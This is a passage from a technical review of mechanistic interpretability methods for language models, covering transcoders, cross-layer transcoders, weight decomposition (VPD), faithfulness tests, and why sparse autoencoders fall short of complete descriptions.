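The KL divergence fell by 39 percent, but the replacement score, the share of influence that starts in the prompt, also fell slightly. The drop in the score may be too small to mean much. More importantly, the replacement's predictions matched the model's much better, but tracing did not improve.

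One possible explanation is that the replacement score uses the absolute size of each contribution, so errors that cancel still count in full. If one error raises a token's score by 1 and another lowers it by 1, the prediction does not change, but the graph still attributes two units of influence to errors. If finetuning worked partly by making errors cancel, the KL divergence would fall but the replacement score would not rise.

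The two measures also use different inputs. During finetuning, the encoders read streams that earlier transcoders had altered. The graphs add the errors back at every layer, so the encoders read the original stream. The replacement score therefore would not measure any improvement in how the encoders handle altered streams.

Lindsey and colleagues did not pursue the method further, but they suggested that the reconstruction error may have needed more weight, or that another form of end-to-end training might work better. A penalty on errors in later layers, like the one Braun and colleagues used, would be a natural candidate, because it raises the training loss for new routes and for cancellation between distant layers.

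### Splitting the weights

Bushnaq and colleagues propose avoiding the problem by not training substitutes for the MLPs. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), splits the model's own weight matrices into simple parts and looks for the few that matter at each token.

Each part is a rank-one matrix, which reads one direction and writes another:

$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top} + \Delta.$$

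Part $c$ takes the dot product of the input with $V_c$ and outputs that multiple of $U_c$. The parts and the remainder $\Delta$ add up exactly to the original matrix, and training keeps $\Delta$ small. There can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, so overlapping directions can each have their own part.

For example,

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = 2\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

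For the input (1, 1), the second part reads 1 − 1 = 0 and adds nothing to the output. Removing it leaves the output at (4, 4), so only the first part matters here.

In a real model, most parts respond at least slightly to the input, so the method has to identify which ones affect the prediction. A second network gives each part an importance between 0 and 1 at each token. The model should give nearly the same prediction when the researcher multiplies each part by any number between its importance and 1. A part with importance 1 has to stay as it is, while a part with importance 0 can be shrunk by any amount or removed. Other terms in the training loss lower the importances, so that few parts count as necessary, and penalize parts that are important on many tokens.

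The prediction has to hold under every combination of these changes, not just the removal of all unimportant parts at once. Suppose one part raises a token's score by 3 and another lowers it by 3. Removing both has no effect, but removing only one shifts the score by 3. The method therefore has to count both as important, even though their effects cancel. There are too many combinations to test them all, so training samples some at random and uses an optimizer, called the adversary, to search for others that do as much damage as possible.

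The team applied VPD to all 24 weight matrices in the attention blocks and MLPs of the four-layer model. About 10,000 parts remained in use, and an average of 205 of them were important at each token.

### How the weight parts score

When the team kept only the parts with an importance above zero, VPD raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 nats. The increase stayed in that range whether they replaced one MLP or all four, and with either kind of encoder input. The mismatched transcoders, by contrast, raised it by 2.9 to 3.5 nats.

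Transcoders of similar sparsity still did better than VPD. VPD's 205 important parts average about 8.5 per matrix, or 17 for the two matrices of an MLP if they are typical, so PLTs with *k* = 16 are a fair comparison. With clean inputs, those PLTs raised the loss by 0.23 nats, while VPD raised it by 0.42. Bushnaq and colleagues see this as the expected downside of faithfulness, because VPD cannot compensate for a particular pattern of errors. VPD did beat PLTs and CLTs trained only to reconstruct activations, but not those also trained on the final predictions.

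This comparison comes from VPD's own developers, and it favors VPD in one respect. VPD's training changes random subsets of parts in random subsets of matrices, which covers situations like all three protocols, while each set of transcoders was trained under only one. A fairer comparison would use transcoders whose training switched between protocols at random. If those were as stable as VPD, its stability would be due to the varied training and not to the use of the original weights.

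The weights also give good reason to expect stability, because VPD keeps the model's architecture and neurons. What remains of an MLP should therefore respond to an altered stream in much the same way as the original. But because the original neurons still sit between an MLP's two matrices, connections that run through them from one part to another are not the simple products of directions that make transcoder features easy to trace.

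VPD's loss is also oddly similar whether it replaces one MLP or all four. An imperfect replacement would normally do less damage when it covers less of the model. Singly trained PLTs add only 0.13 to 0.19 nats for one layer. If replacing a single MLP with VPD adds at least 0.32 nats on average, the four separate losses sum to at least 1.28 nats, yet replacing all four together adds at most 0.42. This may mean that what VPD removes from different layers partly cancels, even though its training aims to prevent reliance on cancellation.

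The results for the whole model, including attention, depend on how much of each unimportant part remains.

| Parts kept in all 24 matrices | Loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 0 |
| All parts, without the remainder $\Delta$ | 2.72 | 0.01 |
| Unimportant parts shrunk at random | 2.84 | 0.13 |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 0.23 |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 0.31 |

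*Loss in nats, from Bushnaq and colleagues.*

The 0.23 nats is lower than the 0.32 to 0.42 in the protocol test, even though it covers attention as well as the MLPs. The two tests probably differ in some other way, so small differences between VPD and the transcoders deserve little weight. Still, 0.23 nats is a good result for a sparse account of every attention block and MLP at once, even in a model this small.

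The models in the last three rows match the original model after it had used 27, 12 and 8 percent of its training compute. For GPT-4 with Gao and colleagues' SAE at a single layer, the figure was 10 percent. The team warns that such comparisons assume both models used their training compute about equally efficiently.

VPD does much worse when the adversary takes more optimization steps. The adversary may change only the supposedly unimportant parts, and each step brings it closer to the most damaging combination of changes.

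| Optimization steps | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

*KL divergence between the original model and VPD under adversarial changes, from Bushnaq and colleagues.*

A uniform guess over the model's 50,277 tokens would have a KL divergence of at most 10.8 nats. After 160 steps, the altered model is therefore far worse than a uniform guess, even though every part with an importance of 1 is intact. The importances fall far short of the method's own standard. Bushnaq and colleagues call the decomposition "clearly not at all robust" to this many steps, but they argue that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable. Transcoders have no directly comparable score, because their inactive features already contribute nothing.

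VPD also finds a different set of parts with each seed. Across seeds, the closest matching directions had an average similarity of about 0.5, slightly higher than for PLTs trained on the final predictions but well below the 0.81 for PLTs trained on reconstruction. The team doubts that a network has only one correct decomposition, so it gives this measure less weight than faithfulness.

In a post that shares the paper's title, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the team says the approach is "more-or-less ready" for models that people care about. The published evidence so far comes from the four-layer model and a two-layer one that writes simple stories. Replying to a reader, one of the researchers conceded that VPD would have trouble separating many circuits in the same layer if every token used all of them. VPD distinguishes mechanisms by the tokens on which each can be removed, and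 there are no such tokens when the mechanisms are always needed together. It can still find a mechanism that is always active, such as attention to the previous token, which it captured with one part in a query matrix and one in a key matrix.

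## If the outputs match, has the computation been reproduced?

A replacement model can match the original in its activations at each layer, in its predictions, or in how it responds when a researcher changes something inside it. An explanation depends most on matching the responses. If a graph shows that feature A causes feature B, then removing A from the original model should weaken B. A replacement could match the original's predictions perfectly and still be wrong about which features cause which.

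Predictions can match even when activations differ, as happens when later transcoders learn through end-to-end training to compensate for the errors of earlier ones. Matching activations perfectly is not enough either. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a CLT with no reconstruction error on its training data might still have learned a different function from the original, with large errors on unfamiliar inputs.

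### A transcoder that memorizes

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows how this can happen. The toy model's original layer returns the absolute value of each input, using two neurons per input, since $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. A transcoder trained on random sparse inputs recovered these neurons almost exactly.

Olah then repeated one input, with ones in the first three places and zeros elsewhere, until it made up 5 percent of the training data. The transcoder learned an extra feature that activated on this input and produced the whole answer. The transcoder had memorized the answer for this input, although the original layer treats it like any other.

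The sparsity penalty favors memorizing the repeated input, because memorizing it takes only one active feature, while the original method takes three. In Olah's experiments, whether memorizing features formed depended on the product of the share of repeated data and the strength of the sparsity penalty.

A smaller version is easy to check by hand. Suppose there are three inputs, none of them negative, so that the original layer simply copies them. In training, either all three equal 1 or at most one is above zero, with a value no greater than 1. A transcoder can fit all of this data with the features

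$$m = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2), \qquad s_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 - x_3),$$

plus $s_2$ and $s_3$, which have the same form as $s_1$ for the other two inputs. Feature $m$ writes its value to all three outputs, and each $s_i$ writes only to output $i$.

| Input | In training? | Original | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0, 0) | Yes | (0.5, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | Yes | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
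| (1, 1, 0) | No | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| (1.1, 1, 1) | No | (1.1, 1, 1) | (1.1, 1.1, 1.1) |

This transcoder has no error on its training data and never uses more than one feature at a time. It scores better on the measures used in most papers than a faithful transcoder, which also has no error but needs three features for (1, 1, 1).

The last row suggests a remedy. Raising the first input slightly changes one output of the original layer but all three outputs of the transcoder. The two layers therefore have different Jacobians at (1, 1, 1), even though their outputs there are identical. Olah proposes adding the difference to the training loss:

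$$\lVert J_{\mathrm{MLP}} - J_{\mathrm{transcoder}} \rVert_F^2,$$

which is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the two matrices. In the small example it equals 6, because the transcoder has six connections between different inputs and outputs that the original lacks. Full Jacobians are too expensive to compute in practice, so Olah compares how the two layers respond to a small push in a random direction. Averaged over many directions, this gives the same penalty up to a constant.

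In the toy model, the penalty removed the memorizing feature, although the features for the three repeated inputs still differed somewhat from the original neurons. A transcoder might also satisfy the penalty without becoming faithful, for instance with barely active features that have large weights. Matching the Jacobian exactly might not be desirable in a real model, because if a property is spread over ten neurons that also help represent other things, the Jacobian contains one large effect for that property and nine small ones that are by-products of superposition.

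Olah describes the note as very preliminary, and it reports no test on a language model. Farnik and colleagues also use a Jacobian in training, but to make the dependence between input and output features sparse. They leave the original MLP in place, so they have no substitute function to check.

Olah also gives a reason to expect only limited divergence. A transcoder has to reproduce the original state after every layer, using a single nonlinear step each time. Two sorting algorithms can produce the same sorted list in different ways, but if their memory contents also had to match after every step, they would probably be the same algorithm.

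### Copenhagen, Denmark and the missing steps

This argument is weaker for CLTs. A CLT also has to reproduce every MLP's output, but a feature at layer 1 can write directly to layer 10 without using anything computed in between.

Matching outputs can hide differences in computation. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer transcoder (PLT) graph contains a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen each other, but the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) graph in *Circuit Tracing* omits the loop.

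Suppose the stream starts with a Copenhagen signal of 4 and no Denmark signal. The first MLP adds the Copenhagen signal to the Denmark signal, which becomes 4. The second adds the Denmark signal to the Copenhagen signal, which becomes 8. The third again adds the Copenhagen signal to the Denmark signal, which becomes 12.

A single CLT feature can reproduce the outputs of all three steps. It reads the initial 4 and writes 1, 1 and 2 times its activation to the three MLP outputs, giving 4, 4 and 8. The outputs match exactly at every layer, whatever the initial strength of the Copenhagen signal. Only some interventions reveal the difference between the feature's computation and the original three steps.

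| Intervention | Final Denmark signal, original | Final Denmark signal, CLT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 12 |
| Erase Copenhagen at the start | 0 | 0 |
| Erase Denmark after the first MLP | 4 | 8 |

In the last case, the original model loses the reinforcement that would have passed through Denmark, but the CLT feature's output is already set. A researcher who relied on the CLT would underestimate how much the answer depends on the early Denmark signal.

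Ameisen and colleagues do not show that their language model itself contains this loop. The PLT graph also describes a replacement, so the loop could in principle come from the PLTs.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* avoids this uncertainty with a network whose algorithm is known, because the researchers set its weights by hand. It takes four inputs, each +1 or −1, and determines whether the first two differ and the last two also differ. The first MLP checks each pair, using four neurons:

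$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b - 1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a - 1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c - d - 1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d - c - 1).$$

The second MLP combines the results with a single neuron, $i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$, which is 1 only if the two values in each pair differ.

With enough sparsity pressure, a CLT trained on all 16 possible inputs reconstructed both MLPs perfectly without ever activating a second-layer feature. Eight first-layer features formed a lookup table that wrote the final answer directly. PLTs also reconstructed both MLPs perfectly, but their second-layer features took the intermediate results as input, as the original neuron does.

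For the input (1, −1, 1, −1), both *e* and *g* equal 1, so the answer is 1. If a researcher sets *e* to 0 before the second MLP reads it, the original model's answer falls to 0. The CLT's answer stays at 1 because its features read only the four inputs.

The sparsity penalty that leads a CLT to merge repeated features also encourages this shortcut, because having an active feature write to more layers adds little to the penalty. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers, its concatenated decoder vector has length 3, while the decoder vectors of nine separate features would have a total length of 9.

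The team found signs of the same tendency in language models. A CLT for GPT-2 Small often had more than three times as many active features at the first layer as at later ones, while PLTs trained in a similar way had about the same number at each layer. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the contribution to the output in CLT graphs came from the first two layers, whereas in PLT graphs it built up steadily with depth. However, the Gemma dictionaries came from different developers, so they may differ in other ways. A CLT should also learn early features if the original model computes something early and merely maintains it.

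More direct evidence comes from the MIT software license, which Gemma-2-2B has memorized, including the word "sell" in a list of permitted actions. In the PLT graph, the prediction of "sell" comes partly from general features for lists of present-tense verbs. These features activated on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing them changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", and the same intervention had a similar effect on an invented license. The team found no equivalent features in the CLT, whose graph suggested pure memorization.

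The interventions make it unlikely that the verb feature is an artifact of the PLTs with no role in the model. They do not prove that the PLT account of the license is right, and the team accepts that the model might actually use a lookup table there.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* recommends cutting the connection between the layers in the original model to tell a shortcut from a feature that the model merely maintains. If the later layer depends on the intermediate result, the behavior should fail. The team's preferred change to training is to penalize the decoder vectors for each layer separately, so that writing to more layers increases the penalty. The team had not tested this, but a reader who tried something similar on Qwen 3 saw little change in how active features were spread across layers. The paper has since appeared in the listings of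 ICML, a machine-learning conference.

Another reader argued that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. One of the researchers replied that two methods of multiplication can agree on every pair of numbers and still be different. Testing on unfamiliar inputs is enough to check for wrong predictions, but telling apart two methods that always multiply correctly requires looking at or changing their intermediate results.

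### Addition by rotation or by table

Transcoders can also lose the geometry of a computation, because training rewards them for preserving information but not its shape. Lindsey and colleagues have observed them "shatter" geometric structures in activations.

Their example is addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. The helix combines a number's size with its position on several circles. One of these circles repeats every ten numbers, so a number's position on it represents the last digit.

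On that circle, each step is a turn of 36 degrees, so the digit 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. Adding the angles gives 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees. The digit at 180 degrees is 5, the last digit of 6 + 9. The same rule works for every other pair of digits.

When Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, they found a lookup table instead of a rotation. One group of CLT features activates when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5. If each group covered one pair of last digits, a complete table would need 55 groups, even ignoring the order of the digits. The table and the rotation give the same last digit for all whole numbers, so comparing answers cannot show which one the model uses.

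The table might not be entirely an artifact of the CLT. A feature adds up its inputs before applying its threshold, so its total input for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 together must equal its total for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must therefore also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which equal 4 and 6. This means a feature computed directly from separate features for the two numbers can't be active only when the sum is 5. An intermediate step is necessary, and the same constraint applies to the model's own neurons.

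Ameisen and colleagues see their features as roughly a high-precision and a low-precision version of the circular method. But some important features, including one for answers that start with 95, don't fit a circular description, so the helix may be an incomplete account too.

Interventions support part of the CLT's account. When the team reversed the features for the final 6 in 36, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, which suggests that the model handles the last digit and the approximate size separately. But the result would be the same if the model used a rotation, since reversing the features would damage the angle for 6.

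Using a single prompt also makes a table more likely to appear. Lindsey and colleagues compare these graphs to execution traces, which record the steps a program took on one input. A graph for 57 + 39 can show how the model reached 96 without revealing a rule for adding any two numbers. Finding the rule usually requires comparing many sums.

### How closely do the responses match?

Ameisen and colleagues measured the effects of interventions more systematically in their 18-layer model. They used the local replacement model, which matches the original exactly until someone intervenes, and kept the attention patterns fixed in both models.

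The team changed the residual stream at one token position in three ways. It added the direction that a feature's encoder reads, added a random direction, or changed the activation of an earlier feature. It then ran both models and subtracted each model's unperturbed activations to isolate the effect of the change at each later layer. Finally, it compared these effects between the two models.

The team considers changes to earlier features the most realistic. Changes in random directions may have little effect on the model, and the replacement is most sensitive to changes in encoder directions.

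One layer after the change, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. For the largest CLT, the similarity ranged from about 0.6 to 0.8, depending on the layer and the kind of change.

The two headline figures fit together. If the effect in the replacement is $s$ times as long as the effect in the original and their cosine similarity is 0.8, the normalized squared error is

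$$1 + s^2 - 2(0.8)s.$$

For effects of equal length, $s = 1$ and the error is 0.4. This is much better than the error of 1 from predicting no effect, but it is large after only one layer.

The discrepancies then grew from layer to layer. The direction of the replacement's effect gradually became less accurate, and its size was sometimes badly wrong. Even with a cosine similarity of 0.8, an effect three times as large as the true effect would have a squared error 5.2 times that of predicting no effect.

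Ameisen and colleagues suspect that normalization causes much of the error in the size of effects. In the original model, a change that lengthens the residual stream vector also increases normalization's divisor, which weakens the change. The local replacement model keeps the old divisor. If this made the effect 20 percent too large at each layer, it would be about six times the correct size after ten layers.

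Larger dictionaries reconstructed activations more accurately but did slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size. Choosing a CLT by its reconstruction error could therefore favor one that responds less faithfully. This might be because larger dictionaries have room for more specialized features, such as the one for the memorized input in Olah's toy model, but the experiment does not test this.

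PLTs matched the direction of effects about as well as CLTs. Their squared error was lower after one layer, but in the largest PLT models it grew slightly faster over several layers. So although CLTs can hide extra steps, this did not clearly put CLTs at a disadvantage on this test. But the test averages over many changes, so it could miss serious errors in a few important chains.

Another test gave a more encouraging result. On 20 prompts, the team switched off each feature in the graph in turn and recorded how much each later feature's activation changed in the original model. These changes had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graph assigned to each pair of features.

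A Spearman correlation compares only rankings. If three features have true effects of 1, 2 and 3 and the graph predicts 1, 10 and 100, the correlation is perfect. The comparison also ignored the sign of each effect. The graphs are therefore fairly good at identifying which features matter to which others, even though the replacement is poor at predicting the size of an effect many layers later.

Some of this agreement is almost guaranteed. With attention fixed, a direct connection in the graph is the overlap between what one feature writes and what another reads, so changing what the first writes will nearly always change the second by about the predicted amount. Effects further along the path are the real test. Suppose the graph shows A activating B, B activating C, and C raising the probability of a word. Suppressing A will almost certainly weaken B, but C and the word's probability may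 not change as predicted.

### What interventions can confirm

A good reply to these problems is that a feature graph is only a hypothesis. Ameisen et al. and Lindsey et al. both treat it as one and test the main claims they draw from it by changing features in the original model. An unfaithful replacement can still suggest a true explanation, and the evidence for that explanation comes from experiments on the original model.

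Suppressing features works well for testing specific claims. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph shows one path from the name and another from the word "sport", both leading to "basketball". Suppressing the features on either path greatly weakened the prediction but had a smaller effect on the other path. This is good evidence that the two paths work in parallel, regardless of how the CLT produced them.

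The published interventions test the graphs only coarsely. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed several features at once, checked whether the effects had the right direction, and reported the range of layers where the effect was largest. They often had to set features to negative values instead of just switching them off. In one test with an acronym, changing a feature for the letter A visibly affected the answer only when they set it to minus five times its normal value. They suspect their features often capture only part of a mechanism.

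Keeping attention fixed also means that neither these experiments nor the graph will show a feature's effects on where the model attends.

Interventions can also confirm a graph that leaves out a step. In the Copenhagen example, erasing the initial signal reduces the final Denmark signal to 0 in both the original and the CLT, so the results match even though the CLT's account is wrong. To find the error, a researcher would have to intervene on the early Denmark signal, but nothing in the CLT graph suggests doing so. Comparing CLT and PLT graphs for the same prompt might suggest where to look.

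Even a successful intervention on a feature may show only how the feature's output affects later layers. In Olah's toy model, subtracting the memorizing feature's output from the original layer's output would affect later layers as the transcoder predicts, because the transcoder and the original layer produce the same vector. But the transcoder computes that vector differently. Changing one input at a time would reveal the difference, since all three outputs would change in the transcoder but only one would change in the original layer.

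The defense therefore covers only the causal claims that researchers have tested, on the prompts where they tested them, and not the rest of the graph or the replacement model as a whole. Ameisen and colleagues set a much higher standard for the whole model, which is to predict how changing any feature at any layer would affect any other feature. They judge their predictions reasonably good for a few layers after a change and much worse many layers later.

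## What does the gap say about features as a complete basis?

Researchers build replacement models in the hope that sparse features are a complete basis for what a network computes. "Complete" can mean at least four things, and the gap between a replacement and its original is evidence against completeness in some of these senses but not others.

The least demanding sense of completeness is spanning, which means that every activation equals some weighted sum of the dictionary's directions. This is trivial to achieve. A reader who objected to Chughtai and Bushnaq's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a critique of methods that split up one layer's activations in isolation, was told that a network's own neurons already represent its activations without error. Sparse approximation is stricter and requires that a few features be enough to approximate each activation. Functional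 substitution requires the features to preserve the model's predictions when they replace every layer, and mechanistic faithfulness requires them to preserve the steps behind those predictions.

A sparse reconstruction can closely approximate a model's activations without preserving its computation. Suppose that the residual stream at every layer is (100, *s*), where *s* is 1 for a singular subject and −1 for a plural one, and that the model chooses between "has" and "have" by the sign of *s*. A dictionary with only the direction (1, 0) reconstructs this as (100, 0). The reconstruction uses a single feature and misses only about 0.01 percent of the squared length, but it drops *s*, so the replacement model has no basis for choosing the verb.

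Matching the MLPs' outputs also does not guarantee that the features use the same mechanism as the original model. In the simplified Copenhagen example, a single CLT feature reproduces every MLP's output, but if a researcher erases the Denmark signal early on, the replacement ends with a different Denmark signal from the original.

A faithful account can fail even the easier tests, such as reconstructing the activations. Chughtai and Bushnaq describe an MLP that approximates *x*² with ten neurons. The next layer reads only one direction in the space of those neurons' activations, the weighted sum that approximates *x*². A single feature for *x*² therefore describes everything the next layer uses, but one direction cannot span ten dimensions, so it may reconstruct the activations badly. Bushnaq writes more generally in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that a model's features "do not need to form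 a basis or dictionary for its activations".

### Five explanations and their predictions

Researchers have proposed several reasons why sparse reconstructions fall short. They predict different things, and more than one may be right.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| The dictionary is too small | The loss increase falls towards zero as the dictionary grows |
| The encoder misses the best sparse code | Better inference with the same dictionary lowers the loss |
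| Some features are multi-dimensional or nonlinear | Part of the error persists in larger dictionaries |
| The computation is not sparse | The loss falls only as L0 rises |
| The model ignores some of the error | Activation error overstates the damage to predictions |

### A larger dictionary

The most direct test varies only the size of the SAE. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight SAEs on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, each twice as large as the one before.

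| Features | L0 | Squared error | Loss not recovered (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 8.5 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 4.5 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 2.9 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 2.2 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 2.0 |

*Five of the eight SAEs of Leask and colleagues. The last column is 100 minus their percentage of loss recovered, relative to zero ablation.*

Each doubling of the dictionary reduced the squared error, but by less each time, from 18 percent for the first doubling to 6 percent for the last. If the gains kept shrinking at their average rate, the error would level off at about 0.96, however large the dictionary became. That extrapolation rests on only eight points, and every SAE saw the same 300 million tokens, so the largest may have needed more training. Still, Gao and colleagues and Engels and colleagues also found that the error levels off above zero.

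Leask and colleagues then used a method called stitching to test how much of a larger dictionary is new. They add one feature from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the feature holds information that the smaller SAE missed. If it gets worse, the smaller SAE already had that information, and the added feature duplicates it. Features tended to improve the reconstruction when their cosine similarity with every direction in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7.

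By that criterion, 657 of the features in the 1,536-feature SAE were new relative to the 768-feature one. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and the closest directions in the smaller dictionary have a similarity to it of only about 0.3. So small dictionaries do miss whole features. But the other 879, more than half, mostly describe information the smaller SAE already captured, in finer detail or with fewer features active. This helps explain why doubling a dictionary's size reduces its error by much less than half.

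### A better encoder

Even with the right dictionary, an SAE has to choose the features for each activation with one matrix multiplication and one simple nonlinear function. Sparse coding, an older method, instead searches separately for the best short list of features for each activation. The amortization gap is how far the SAE's choice falls short of the best one. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that an encoder of this form must have such a gap if there are more features than dimensions and two or more can be active at once, even when a search could find the exact answer.

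For example, suppose three features have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and at most two are active at a time. When features 1 and 2 are active, feature 1's strength is the activation's first coordinate. When features 1 and 3 are active, it is the first coordinate minus the second. So the activation (2, 3) contains feature 1 at strength 2, and (2, −3) contains it at strength 5. An encoder row applies the same weights to every activation, so it can't compute both strengths correctly. A search can find which pair fits the activation and then apply the rule for that pair.

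On synthetic data with known features, better inference improved the estimates of feature strengths. When the methods had to learn both the dictionary and the strengths, the correlation between estimated and true strengths was over 10 percent higher for sparse coding than for SAEs.

O'Neill and colleagues found a smaller gain in a language model. On layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, an ordinary SAE had a normalized squared error of 0.061 with 36 active features per token. Giving it a small MLP as its encoder lowered the error to 0.055 with 31 active features, so nine tenths of the error remained. Sparse coding had a higher error, 0.070, but used only about 19 features after they dropped values close to zero. They had also not optimized it for data on this scale. The slower search that Engels and colleagues tried on a Gemma SAE also helped only slightly.

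These results make the encoder an unlikely main cause, but they do not rule it out. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that the amortization gap closes only if the encoder is both expressive enough and trained well enough, and an MLP encoder may not be trained well enough. Neither test measured how the model's predictions changed when several layers ran on the improved codes.

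A stronger encoder would also make a transcoder harder to trace, because it would put unlabelled neurons back between one feature and the next. O'Neill and colleagues found that features with an MLP encoder were easier to interpret, with a median automated score of 0.83 compared with about 0.6 for the ordinary SAE. But that score measures how well people can describe when a feature is active, not how easily they can trace what activated it.

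### Features with more than one dimension

Some properties aren't represented along a single straight line. Leask and colleagues cite earlier work in which a group of GPT-2 features forms a cycle for the days of the week. GPT-2 Small's representation of token position lies along a curve. Chughtai and Bushnaq found that SAEs at the very start of the model use a set of features to cover the curve's many small segments.

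This takes many features, but adding more reduces the error. Suppose a property moves around a circle and the dictionary covers it with evenly spaced directions, one active at a time. With 10 directions, the best reconstruction misses 3.2 percent of the squared length on average, and with 100 it misses 0.03 percent. If two features can be active at once, four directions, one each way along two perpendicular axes, remove the error.

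The number of features needed to cover a surface grows quickly with its dimension. On a surface with *d* dimensions, halving the distance between neighboring directions takes about $2^d$ times as many of them, so with one feature active the squared error falls roughly as $W^{-2/d}$ for a dictionary of $W$ features. In ten dimensions, a dictionary 64 times as large removes only a little over half of the squared error. Across the range of dictionary sizes that researchers can train, such a slow decline would be hard to distinguish from an error that has stopped falling.

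Engels and colleagues fitted the SAE's error as the sum of a part that shrinks as the SAE grows and a part that does not. The shrinking part fell as $W^{-0.317}$, which this formula gives for surfaces of about six dimensions. I would not read much into the match, because a long tail of rare one-dimensional features could produce the same curve. This explanation also predicts the part that did not shrink, but errors that the SAE itself introduces would leave one too.

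### How sparse is the computation?

A network might also use so many of its parts on each token that no short list could describe them. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of a model is needed to reproduce a prediction, using ten language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. It treats the model as a graph whose edges include each MLP's contribution at each token and what each attention head carries from one token to another. For a 100-token text, a model with 32 layers and 32 heads has about five million edges. The method works backwards from the final token, keeps the edges that carry the largest vectors, and switches off the rest.

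About 0.1 percent of the edges were enough to recover the most likely next token, and one percent recovered 40 to 60 percent of the probability mass. Getting beyond 60 percent took about ten times as many edges, mostly in later layers and increasingly from attention. Predictions needed more edges when the model was uncertain.

If features behave like these edges, a sparse replacement would get the top token right at a much lower L0 than it would need to match the whole distribution, and its KL divergence would fall slowly as L0 rose. But this evidence is indirect, because each edge carries a whole vector, which might hold a few features or hundreds. Choosing edges by size also may not find the smallest set that works, so the computation may be sparser than it appears here.

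A bend in the curve of error against L0, the number of active features, would be more direct evidence. If a typical token really involved about 100 features, a good dictionary's error should fall steeply up to an L0 of about 100 and then flatten out near zero. Smith (2024), discussing *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, suggested that true features might produce some such transition as researchers vary an SAE's settings, but knew of no evidence for one, even in toy models. Poduval et al. and Bushnaq et al. both found lower losses with more active features, but any sparse approximation should improve when it can use more terms.

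### Errors the model ignores

Activations also contain structure that the model never uses. In one of Chughtai and Bushnaq's examples, a model computes a function of two inputs that always lie on a complicated curve, but it treats the inputs as independent. The curve is a property of the data, and a dictionary can misrepresent it without affecting the model's computation. In the *x*² example, errors perpendicular to the one direction that the next layer uses are also harmless.

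Some of the measured error seems to be of this kind, since Karvonen's SAEs finetuned on KL divergence alone kept a low prediction loss despite their large reconstruction error. The comparisons with random vectors in GPT-2 Small showed that the errors of ordinary SAEs are more harmful.

This explanation can account for a large activation error with a small loss increase, but not for the loss increase itself. The loss is measured after the later layers have run, so errors in parts of the activations that those layers don't use don't contribute to it.

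### The strong feature hypothesis

The idea that a large enough dictionary of features would completely describe a model depends on assumptions that researchers seldom state. Smith, who worked on SAEs at Google DeepMind, separates two versions of the linear representation hypothesis. In the weak version, which Smith considers well supported, networks represent many properties as directions in activation space. In the strong version, they represent essentially everything this way. If the strong version is true and every direction has a single meaning that people can understand, a large enough dictionary would be complete. Smith calls this combination of assumptions the strong feature hypothesis and argues that it is probably false.

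One objection is that a useful variable need not correspond to anything meaningful in the text. A computer program may count how many times it has repeated a step. Someone who looked only at the inputs for which the count is 3 might find no common theme, although the counter's role in the program is simple. Researchers usually label features by looking at the texts that activate them, so they would miss such a variable or mark it as uninterpretable.

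Smith's more radical objection is that a model may have knowledge that no feature represents. The chess program AlphaZero, for example, may prefer move A to move B because a search 200 moves deep found better positions after A. The program then acts on the fact that A is better without necessarily representing the reasons anywhere. Smith calls this tacit representation, a term borrowed from the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

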